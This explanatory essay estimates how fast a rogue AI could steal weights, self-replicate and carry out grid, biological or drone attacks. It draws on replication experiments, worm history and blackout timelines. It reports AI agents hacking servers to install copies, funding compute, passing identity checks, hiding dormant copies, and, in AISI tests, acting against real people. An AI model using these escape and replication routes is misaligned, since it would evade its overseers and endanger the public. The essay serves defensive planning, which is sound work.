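A hidden mark could help a company trace which data centre stolen weights came from and how long ago, though it doesn't slow the theft. Brown and colleagues wrote a 128-bit code into a model's weights that records when and where that copy was made. Writing the code took a tenth of a second on one processor, and it remained readable after further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

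After the transfer, a person or program also has to load the copy onto suitable hardware and keep it running, and a heavily compressed copy needs retraining first. People may therefore still have time to act, though they would have to search for the copy outside the company's own systems.

As of October 2026, no model was publicly known to have taken its own weights from a developer. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI systems have broken into other networks and out of their own, but describes a full escape as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". OpenAI's account of the July attack describes no theft of weights.

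Companies have reported large-scale distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this to leading American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The new model imitates the original, usually less well. Because the original's weights never leave the data centre, a traffic cap sized for normal use won't prevent distillation.

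The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft, and the reporting rules in California and the EU would not necessarily make it public.

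## How fast could a rogue AI gain computing power and multiply?

Running stolen weights requires a computer with the right chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), with enough memory to hold the whole model. A model of 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 54 GB and fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB. A model of one trillion parameters at one byte each needs at least 13 such GPUs, and in practice probably 16, because running the model also takes working memory.

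A rogue AI would have to rent these machines, buy them or break into them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives rental prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, an older GPU, and $5 to $8 an hour for a pair of newer H100s. At those prices, running the small model on one A100 costs about $170 to $340 a week, and running the large one on 16 H100s costs about $6,700 to $10,800.

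The machine's owner also has to leave the copy running. A cloud company will cut off a customer who stops paying, and the owner of a hacked server may notice that an expensive chip is always busy. One loaded copy can run many agents at once, so a rogue AI could have far more agents than copies. But the agents would share the same chips, and beyond some point each extra agent would slow down the others.

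### METR's analysis of 2024

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, a model's weights first leak or become public, and someone starts a copy that nobody controls. The copy earns or steals money and buys computing power for more copies. The copies spread across many hidden groups of machines to avoid being shut down. Finally, a population of copies that can do the work of thousands or millions of people causes large-scale harm.

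METR found no decisive barrier to a population of that size, if the agents were capable enough. It calculated that they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for email scams in which fraudsters pose as a company's managers or suppliers. At $1.50 per GPU per hour, $200 million a year would pay for about 15,000 copies running on one GPU each. But victims take time to answer emails and approve payments, so that income would probably build up over months.

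Whether authorities could cut off rented computing power is disputed. Cloud companies can suspend a customer within minutes, and governments could make them check who is behind every large order. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two technologies, argues that a cryptocurrency wallet does not make an agent autonomous, since whoever administers its servers can still shut them down.

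METR thought an AI could get past basic identity checks with shell companies, or buy gaming GPUs in ordinary shops. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a growing number of services that sell access to models and cloud machines for cryptocurrency, so an agent might not need a bank account. Identity checks also wouldn't stop an AI from using machines it has broken into.

Authorities probably couldn't block every seller from supplying a rogue AI, but they could block the big ones. An AI that has to buy machines a few at a time from obscure sellers will multiply much more slowly, and each purchase gives investigators something to trace.

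### Earning money and passing identity checks

There is little public evidence of agents supporting themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 report of an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That would roughly pay for one small copy.

Suppose each copy earns *e* dollars a week, costs *c* dollars a week in rent, and spends all its income on next week's machines. The number of copies then changes by a factor of *e*/*c* every week. With earnings of $200 and the lowest rent, $168, the number would double in about four weeks. With a rent of $336, it would shrink by 40% a week. For the number to double every week, each copy would have to earn twice its rent. Today's agents could probably earn more than the blogging agent did, but thousands of copies doing the same work would compete with one another.

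AISI's RepliBench tests measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself, such as passing financial services' identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a selection of 11 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and machines, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

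AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If success at one stage didn't affect the next, a model that completed each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) found similar gaps, with models still struggling to pass identity checks, set up lasting installations and get past realistic security. Models have since improved at all three. In 2026, an agent in AISI's cyber tests invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer, though banks require stronger proof of identity. Newer experiments have tested the stages of breaking in and installing copies in sequence.

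### Palisade's chain of copies

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published one of these experiments in May 2026. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a named server and install a working copy of a model there. Each server ran a website that held the server's password, and the researchers had planted one easy weakness in the website. The servers had suitable GPUs and no defences. A run counted as a success once the new copy answered requests.

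| Model doing the work | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, free to download | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, free to download | 16 of 48 (33%) |

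GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 other runs, so it made a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves.

The rise from 6% to 81% within a year came almost entirely from better performance after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 got into the server and located the model's files in 35 of 36 runs, but it moved the weights across in only eight. Opus 4.6 moved them across in 35. The trend therefore shows that models have become much better at installing and running other models, but it gives little evidence of how they would do against a server that is hard to enter.

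In a separate test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy replicated to Finland, and the Finnish copy replicated to India. Each hop required finding a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports an average of about 50 minutes per hop. Transferring the model's 54 GB takes only seven minutes at 1 Gbit/s, so the agent probably spent most of each hop breaking in and setting up software.

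A single chain doesn't show how often chains succeed. When the researchers tested the larger Qwen model one hop at a time, it succeeded in 19% of runs on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

Palisade also built a public simulator, in which Opus produces about 13,000 copies in 12 hours. It uses the success rates and times from the experiment and gives the agents an unlimited supply of servers to attack. Palisade calls the result an upper limit, because the test servers were weakly defended and the agents knew which ones to attack.

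The 13,000 figure also calls for caution because it seems to require every copy to be as good as Opus 4.6, but Opus installed Qwen in the experiment. If every copy tries one new server every 50 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the population grows 1.81-fold each round and reaches about 5,000 after 12 hours, or 13,000 if a round takes 45 minutes. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, 50-minute rounds would produce about 60 copies after 12 hours.

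### The Toronto worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop one by fixing the flaws it uses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine.

They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines that included servers, office computers and small devices. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. In two runs it produced a copy seven generations removed from the original. Most attempts to take over a machine failed, but other copies later tried different methods on the same machine.

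That is about one new copy every eight hours, much slower than Palisade's chain. The worm used a 2025 model that fits on one GPU, and it had to navigate a varied network on its own. The number of copies grew at a steady rate at first and then levelled off. The network was so small that the copies soon had only a few difficult targets left.

The conditions still favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had security software. Only five of the 33 machines had GPUs, and copies on the others sent their queries to a GPU machine. In the main runs, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for every copy, so Guan and colleagues warn that their times may be optimistic. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a newly captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

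Anthropic has run similar experiments with household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the steps but struggled to complete the whole process, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic thought these models might be months away from succeeding. GLM-5.2 (the downloadable model that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in) and stronger models did complete the process, but in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

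Such devices are far more common than GPU servers, but a TV box usually has only a few gigabytes of memory, and a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB even at half a byte per parameter. Most would have to send queries to a larger machine running the model, as in Toronto. They would give a rogue AI more places to hide but hardly any more computing power.

### Why Slammer was so much faster

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had already fixed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. The number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers.

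Slammer could spread like this because it fit in a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine sent the packet to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. By contrast, the larger of Palisade's Qwen models takes up 119 GB, about 300 million times as much. An agent also has to explore the target, install software and check that everything works.

Code Red, a 2001 worm that had to wait for each target to respond, doubled its numbers every 37 minutes and infected more than 359,000 machines in one day. An AI that copies itself in 50 minutes is therefore nearly as fast as an ordinary worm of that time.

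Many network administrators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but the worm had infected almost every machine it could long before the first filters were in place. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast. They also noted that Slammer was unusually easy to filter, because its packets were easy to recognise and few important services used the same channel. A copy of an AI model would be harder to filter, because it looks like any other large file and companies that work with AI move such files all the time.

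An agent can also be small enough to copy in less than a second. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay about agents like those built with the free software OpenClaw, points out that a few text files define such an agent, which relies on a model hosted elsewhere. The company running that model can cut the agent off, unless the agent finds another supplier or a model it can run itself.

### What the doubling time implies

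If one copy starts at time zero and the number of copies doubles every *d*, then after time *t* there are:

*N* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

It takes ten doublings to reach about 1,000 copies and 20 to reach about a million.

| Doubling time | 1,000 copies after | 1 million copies after | Copies after 1 hour | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 85 seconds | under 3 minutes | no machines left | no machines left |
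| 50 minutes (one Palisade hop) | 8.3 hours | 16.6 hours | 2.3 | about 21,600 |
| 1 week (renting machines) | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 1 | 1 |

The one-week figure is invented, for an AI that earns money and rents its machines. It is generous given what agents are publicly known to have earned so far.

If the number of copies doubles every 50 minutes, an engineer who responds in 15 minutes to an hour will find one or two. If the response takes five hours and 34 minutes, as OpenAI's did on 19 July 2026, there would be about 100. After one day the formula gives about 470 million, far more than the number of data-centre GPUs in the world, so growth must slow well before then.

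### Running out of machines

Growth slows as copies use up the machines that can run them. If there are *K* suitable machines and the copies come across them at random, a share of their attempts goes to machines that already have a copy. The number of copies then follows a logistic curve:

*N* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*d*))

Moore and colleagues found that Code Red closely followed a curve of this kind, and that Slammer did too until its own traffic jammed the networks. With a 50-minute doubling time and 1,000 suitable machines, the two formulas give:

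| Time | Copies with unlimited machines | Copies with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 64 | 60 |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 1,024 | 506 |
| 10 hours | 4,096 | 804 |
| 12 hours | about 21,600 | 956 |

The limit caps how large the population gets, but it makes almost no difference in the first five hours, so it does little to help anyone trying to catch it early.

Scarcity does help early on if the copies have to search for their targets. When searching takes up most of the time, the doubling time depends on how many machines each copy can check and on the share of them that are suitable:

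doubling time ≈ 0.69 / (machines checked per second × share that are suitable)

Each machine infected by Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and roughly one in 57,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses belonged to a vulnerable machine. With these figures, the formula gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5.

If a copy of a rogue AI could examine 1,000 servers an hour, and one in 100,000 had a suitable GPU and a weakness the copy could use (both figures are invented), the number of copies would double every 69 hours. The 50 minutes needed for breaking in and copying would add little to that time. Air and colleagues also think that finding such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their agents didn't have to search, because the researchers had told them where the target servers were.

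However, an AI might gain many GPUs at once. A company that trains models may have thousands of GPUs in one building, and a single administrator password could give access to all of them. The number of copies would then grow as fast as the machines could load the weights, perhaps within minutes. People could also stop these copies much more easily, because one owner controls all the machines and can switch them off together.

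### The weakness of the test networks

Critics of the Palisade experiment say that its servers were too easy to break into. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts worry more about criminals who use agents to automate known techniques than about an AI acting on its own. That is a fair point about who is likely to start such an attack, but a criminal's worm would spread just as fast.

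Palisade acknowledges that its targets were weak but argues that the barriers won't last, because hacking is among AI's fastest-improving abilities. Its own results support this only to a limited extent, since they mostly show progress in copying rather than hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy network, which had no planted weaknesses, is better evidence.

The same test suggests that spreading through well-protected networks would be slow. If a copy needed GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours to capture each new host, plus 50 minutes to install itself, the number of copies would double about every 16 hours and reach 1,000 in about a week. A model that strong would probably need more than one GPU, which would rule out many hosts. Active defenders would slow the spread further or limit it to weakly protected machines.

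So the 50 minutes is best read as the speed of an AI that already knows of many vulnerable machines. No public evidence suggests that a rogue AI could keep up that speed on the open internet, but it is the right figure to plan for inside a company where hundreds of GPU servers share a password.

### Stopping one copy and removing thousands

The first copy is the easiest to stop because it runs in one place, and if that place is still inside the company, one team can switch it off. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test, and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A copy that multiplied every 50 minutes would have made one more copy in that time, or perhaps two.

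An hour is enough time only if someone notices the copying when it starts. Air and colleagues list several signs of an AI copying itself, including large file transfers and busy GPUs, but these are routine in ordinary AI work. They also expect new copies to appear faster than people can find and stop them. A serious intrusion typically goes unnoticed for two weeks, and in that time an AI that doubled its number of copies every 50 minutes would take over every machine it could reach.

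Removing thousands of copies is harder, because they may run on machines that belong to hundreds of owners in many countries. Someone has to find each machine, persuade its owner to act and check that nothing remains. If that takes two hours per machine, 5,000 machines take 10,000 hours, or five weeks for 50 people. Meanwhile, the remaining copies keep spreading, and they can reinfect cleaned machines, as Guan and colleagues point out about their worm.

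Defenders therefore have to slow the spread before they start shutting down copies. If the number of copies doubles in a time *d*, the average copy starts a new one about every 1.44 × *d*. The population shrinks only if defenders shut down the average copy sooner than that.

| Doubling time | Average copy must be gone within |
|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 50 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1 week | 10 days |

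No organisation could find and remove copies on other people's machines within 72 minutes on average. But defenders can lengthen the doubling time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that dividing networks into separate parts, isolating infected machines, cancelling passwords and repairing flaws would still block the Toronto worm's routes. Repairing one flaw wouldn't be enough, because the worm looks for others. It also used three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. If these measures stretched the doubling time from 50 minutes to a week, defenders would have an average of ten days to remove each copy, which is long enough to phone the machines' owners.

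The count of known copies may also be too low. Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that a smarter worm could stop scanning once it had infected every machine it could reach. If Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, they thought, defenders would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. A rogue AI could likewise leave copies of its weights on disks without running them. Those copies would use no GPU time and send no traffic, so defenders could find them only by searching the disks.

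## How long would a large-scale attack take?

A rogue AI that has spread to thousands of machines would still have to carry out an attack before it could hurt many people. It might try to cut off electricity, spread a disease or use weapons. How long the attack would take depends on which part of it is being timed.

Preparation is everything an attacker must do before it can cause harm at will, such as getting into control systems or building a weapon. Execution runs from the first harmful act until the attacker has done what it planned. The spread of harm is the period when the damage then grows, whether or not the attacker does anything more. One phase can last thousands of times as long as another, and people who say an attack takes seconds are often timing only the execution.

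Electricity offers the best evidence, because investigators have timed both deliberate attacks on power companies and a collapse that nobody intended.

### Ukraine's power companies in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American power industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, concludes that the attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They used that time to steal passwords, move from office computers to the control systems, and learn three different sets of control software.

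The power started to go off at about 3:35 in the afternoon. Several people operated the companies' controls remotely and opened the circuit breakers, the large switches that connect substations to the grid. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the American cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with the companies' staff. The preparation lasted more than 8,000 times as long as the attacks themselves.

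The attackers also wiped computers and disabled equipment that the companies used to control substations remotely, in order to slow down the repairs. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within hours (three at the company that first reported the outage), though the companies were still running under constraints two months later. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached few of the country's customers.

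A year later, attackers automated their attack with software written specially to disrupt a grid, but the damage did not last longer. According to Slowik (2018), the software cut off a substation of the national grid company at 23:53 on 17 December 2016, and the company switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes.

An AI agent could probably have opened all the breakers in the 2015 attack within seconds, since it would not need a person at each screen, but customers would have lost power at most half an hour sooner. AI could save an attacker much more time in preparation. In a warning about an AI hacking tool, the FBI said that some intruders went from choosing a target to privileged access "in under three hours" (quoted in Shalev, 2026, *America Is Under Cyberattack by New Autonomous Agent Hackers*). In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks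 using AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026).

To cause a blackout, though, attackers need more than privileged access to a company's computers. The Ukrainian attackers also had to learn how each company ran its network. An AI could presumably learn this faster than people can, but nobody has published a test of how quickly one can do so on a real grid.

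### Poland in December 2025

Defenders did better in the more recent attacks on Poland's energy companies, on 29 December 2025. The attackers tried to destroy data and equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturer.

At the larger plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, the first suspicious activity dated from March, nine months before the attackers ran their data-wiping program. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, the plant's security software kept decoy files on its machines and blocked any program that began to alter the decoys. It halted the wiping on more than 100 machines where the program had already started, and it stopped a modified version that the attackers tried the same day. A person would probably have responded too late to save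 most of those machines.

According to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attack on the smaller plant began at about 7:00 a.m. and shut down a steam turbine, but the outage was short because human operators responded promptly. Recovery began at about 7:30, while the intruders were still active in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity (The Hacker News, 2026).

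The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating. CERT Polska found that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. An attacker who wants a national blackout has to do much more than break into some power stations.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how quickly a large grid can fail, though it was not an attack. The times below are local time in Spain and come from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, and from the briefing on its investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). A megawatt (MW) is a million watts.

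| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | The voltage in Spain begins to vary noticeably |
| 12:03–12:07 and 12:19–12:21 | Power and frequency swing back and forth, and Spanish and French operators act to calm them |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
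| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian grid collapses completely |
| 12:44 | The first line from France is live again |
| 00:22 on 29 April | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 on 29 April | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

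The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first disconnection and eight seconds after the second. Restoring it took about fifteen and a half hours.

The immediate cause was high voltage. Power stations disconnect automatically when the voltage could damage their equipment. But some of the generators that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused more to disconnect.

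Operators could lower the voltage with equipment called shunt reactors, but in Spain staff had to connect them manually. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

Automatic systems quickly disconnected some customers in both countries, but this could not stop the collapse because engineers had designed the response for a different failure. It is meant to restore the balance when a grid has too little generation and its frequency drops. High voltage caused this collapse, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further because it lightens the load on power lines.

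Some of the automatic protection probably made things worse. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blames power stations that disconnected while the voltage was still within the range in which they had to stay connected. Red Eléctrica operates the Spanish grid, so it has an interest in blaming the generators. But ENTSO-E's panel also found many protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that when the first transformer disconnected, the main grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435.

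People could have prevented the blackout only before 12:33. They had two hours of unusual voltages and half an hour of more obvious trouble in which to act. The measures they took calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. As on the *Stark*, the useful decisions came before the best-known part of the event.

### Why machines handle faults and people handle restoration

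If a tree falls on a power line, the current surges almost at once and can burn out equipment. A protective relay measures the surge and opens a breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. The measurement is simple and the action affects one line. Faults on overhead lines often clear, and the breaker can then close again a moment later. Power stations that provide reserves also respond automatically when the grid's frequency changes. European rules require them to start responding within two seconds and to respond fully within 30.

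Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators restoring a dead grid begin with a few that can start without it, or use power from a neighbouring country. They then reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping generation and demand in balance, because a mistake can bring down the part they have just restored. They also have to find out what is damaged and decide which customers to reconnect first.

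Spain got its first power from France and Morocco, while Portugal started with two of its own power stations. The first attempts at both Portuguese stations failed, and they succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Operators had to change their plans as they went and had hours to do so.

After an attack, operators would also have to make sure that the intruder could not switch everything off again. In Ukraine, staff avoided much of this problem by working the equipment by hand. A company that has lost the staff or skills to do that would take longer to recover.

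### How the harm from a blackout grows

Most of the harm from a blackout comes after the collapse. At 10 p.m. on 28 April, more than nine hours after the collapse, only about half of the affected area had power again, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. At least seven people died as an indirect result, three of them from carbon monoxide from emergency generators. That is a small number of deaths for an event that cut off nearly 60 million people. To kill on a much larger scale, an attacker would probably have to keep the power off for much longer.

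*What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) quotes William Banks, a law professor who expects a successful attack on part of the American grid to leave customers without power for days or weeks. The outage could last longer if the attack destroys equipment, since a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. A hospital that gets its electricity back early may still be unable to work if its water supply has failed. Skinner also cites a 2018 federal study that found nobody understood these dependencies well enough to say how long each service would last.

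Officials might not know at first that they were dealing with an attack. In November 2026 a string of outages in the United States halted flights and disrupted banks. Officials said they had found no evidence of malicious actors, but members of Congress from both parties were still asking for explanations. But crews can start restoring power before anyone has determined the cause.

### Biological attacks

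An attacker would have to obtain a dangerous organism, produce enough of it and release it. This work is physical, and experiments fail and deliveries arrive late. Between about 1990 and 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to make biological weapons. It had money and trained scientists, but it is not known to have killed anyone with these weapons. AI might shorten the research and planning, but a rogue AI without a laboratory would still need people or machines to do the physical work. Suppliers, colleagues and police would have chances to notice something over months or years, while deciding whether to investigate takes only hours or days.

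The release may be quick and leave no visible sign. In the United States in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax, the first postmarked 18 September. Doctors confirmed the first case 16 days later, on 4 October. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the number of victims depended on how many people had handled or breathed in the powder. Health officials recommended antibiotics for about 10,000 people who might have been exposed, so action after the release could still protect many of them.

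Most victims of a contagious disease would catch it long after its release, because the number of cases keeps doubling, as the number of AI copies would. Covid-19 cases doubled about every three days in several countries in March 2020. At that rate, a 15-minute delay adds about 0.2% to the number of cases, a one-day delay adds 26%, and a one-week delay multiplies the number by five. If AI copies doubled every 50 minutes, a 15-minute delay would let their number grow by 23%.

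Saving minutes on a decision therefore makes very little difference in an epidemic, but detecting it a week earlier helps a great deal. The earliest known Covid-19 patients fell ill in early December 2019. Chinese authorities announced a cluster of cases on 31 December, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Routine testing of sewage and of patients with unexplained illness could shorten the first delay, and governments could shorten the second by agreeing beforehand on what they would do. Nobody can take back a disease once it is spreading, so the response consists of tests, isolation, treatment and vaccines, which take many people weeks or months of work.

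### Drones and missiles

A physical attack can take very long to prepare and very little time to carry out. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from lorries near the bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning.

The launch distance largely determines how much warning the defenders get. A small drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 1 km in 50 seconds and 5 km in about four minutes. A larger propeller-driven drone, at 50 metres a second, needs almost three hours to fly 500 km, which is long enough for people to track it and decide how to stop it. Ukraine prepared for months to smuggle its drones close to the bases, which gave the defenders hours less warning.

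In the last few seconds of an attack, a base could use the same point defences against a rogue AI as against any other enemy. But very few power stations or cities have such weapons. A large enough swarm could also exhaust their ammunition, since a Phalanx mounting holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for about half a minute of firing.

A rogue AI would first have to buy, build or seize weapons and get them into position. Hacking existing drones might take only hours or days, like an ordinary computer break-in, but most civilian drones carry no explosives, so someone would have to attach them. Unlike computing power, explosives are hard to buy without being asked questions.

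### An AI that already controls weapons

An AI needs little of this preparation if a military has already given it control of armed systems. It would not have to break in, and its orders would arrive through the proper channels. Similarly, PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds because the agent had found a working password.

The time available to stop an attack depends on how ready the weapons are. Suppose an AI controls 100 armed drones on patrol 2 km from a town. At 20 metres a second, they would reach it in 100 seconds. In that time, an officer would have to notice that they had left their route, rule out a legitimate order and stop them. If the same drones were in a hangar without batteries or explosives, people would need hours to get them ready, and any of those people could ask why.

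Cutting the drones' radio link might not stop them, because enemies jam radio links and armies therefore want drones that can carry on without one. A drone that lands when it loses contact is safer if its controller goes rogue but less useful in a war. Nearby air defences might not help either, because their crews set them up to avoid shooting at friendly aircraft, and these drones would look friendly.

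A limit on how many weapons are armed at one time would work no matter how fast the AI acted. If each of the 100 drones carries one explosive charge, they can make at most 100 strikes before people rearm them. The limit fails if the AI also controls the machines that rearm the drones.

If the AI attacked another country, the harm could spread much further, because that country's government might take the attack for an act of war and retaliate. In RAND's exercises, participants' choices depended heavily on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI. A government that had lost control of its weapons could phone the victim at once and explain, which would be humiliating but might prevent a war. It could have minutes or days to make that call, depending on how the victim chose to respond.

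Most weapons that choose their own targets today, such as Phalanx, do not make plans. The danger described here arises when people give authority over many weapons at once to an agent that can plan, and they can take as long as they like to decide whether to do so.

### Times for each kind of attack

The times for electricity come mainly from the Ukrainian, Polish and Iberian cases. The other times are rough estimates, because no rogue AI has carried out such an attack.

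| Attack | Preparation and its signs | Execution and its signs | Spread of harm and its signs | Where a person could still intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a power grid | Months in known cases, perhaps days for a capable AI. Odd logins, stolen passwords | Seconds to half an hour. Breakers open, generators disconnect | Hours to a day, or weeks if equipment is destroyed. Water and phones begin to fail | During preparation, and throughout restoration |
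| Biological attack | Months to years. Suspicious orders, unexplained laboratory work | Minutes to days. Often no sign | Days to weeks before many people are ill, then possibly months. Unusual illnesses, test results | During preparation, and from the first cases onwards |
| Drones or missiles | Weeks to years. Purchases, shipments, break-ins | Seconds to minutes from nearby, hours for slow drones from far away. Radar tracks, sightings | Immediate at the target, then hours to days if governments retaliate. Casualties, troop movements | During preparation, during a long flight, and before retaliation, but not in the last seconds |
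| AI already in control of weapons | Almost none. Perhaps odd orders or suspicious reasoning | Seconds to minutes if the weapons are armed and nearby. Weapons leave their assigned area | As for drones or missiles | Before giving the AI control, when arming or rearming the weapons, and before retaliation |

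## Would a more capable AI leave people no time?

The times for break-ins, copying and attacks come from human attackers and from AI systems that existed by late 2026. Later systems might be much faster, especially if they can improve themselves. They might also hide their preparations and strike everywhere at once, giving people no warning. Both possibilities are serious objections to planning around today's figures, but they support different kinds of defence.

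### Fast, moderate and slow takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" for the change from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. He distinguished three speeds of takeoff.

| Takeoff | How long it takes | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they had already prepared |
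| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions and defences, with little time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Debate, experiment and create new institutions |

He also described the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of further improvement

Once an AI does most of the design work on its successors, each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next one. Progress accelerates if that effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

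Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that an AI could become much more capable very quickly. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans have built cities and reactors. He took this as evidence that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each fission sets off, on average, slightly less than one more, and grows if each sets off slightly more than one. An AI might cross a similar threshold with little outward sign.

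Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that many people would profit from an AI that is good at improving AI, so somebody will probably build a mediocre one before anybody builds a brilliant one. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution was not selecting them for technology, whereas AI companies work directly on the abilities they want. He expected the world economy to double within four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3% growth, so even this "slow" takeoff, which is moderate in Bostrom's terms, would be very fast by comparison.

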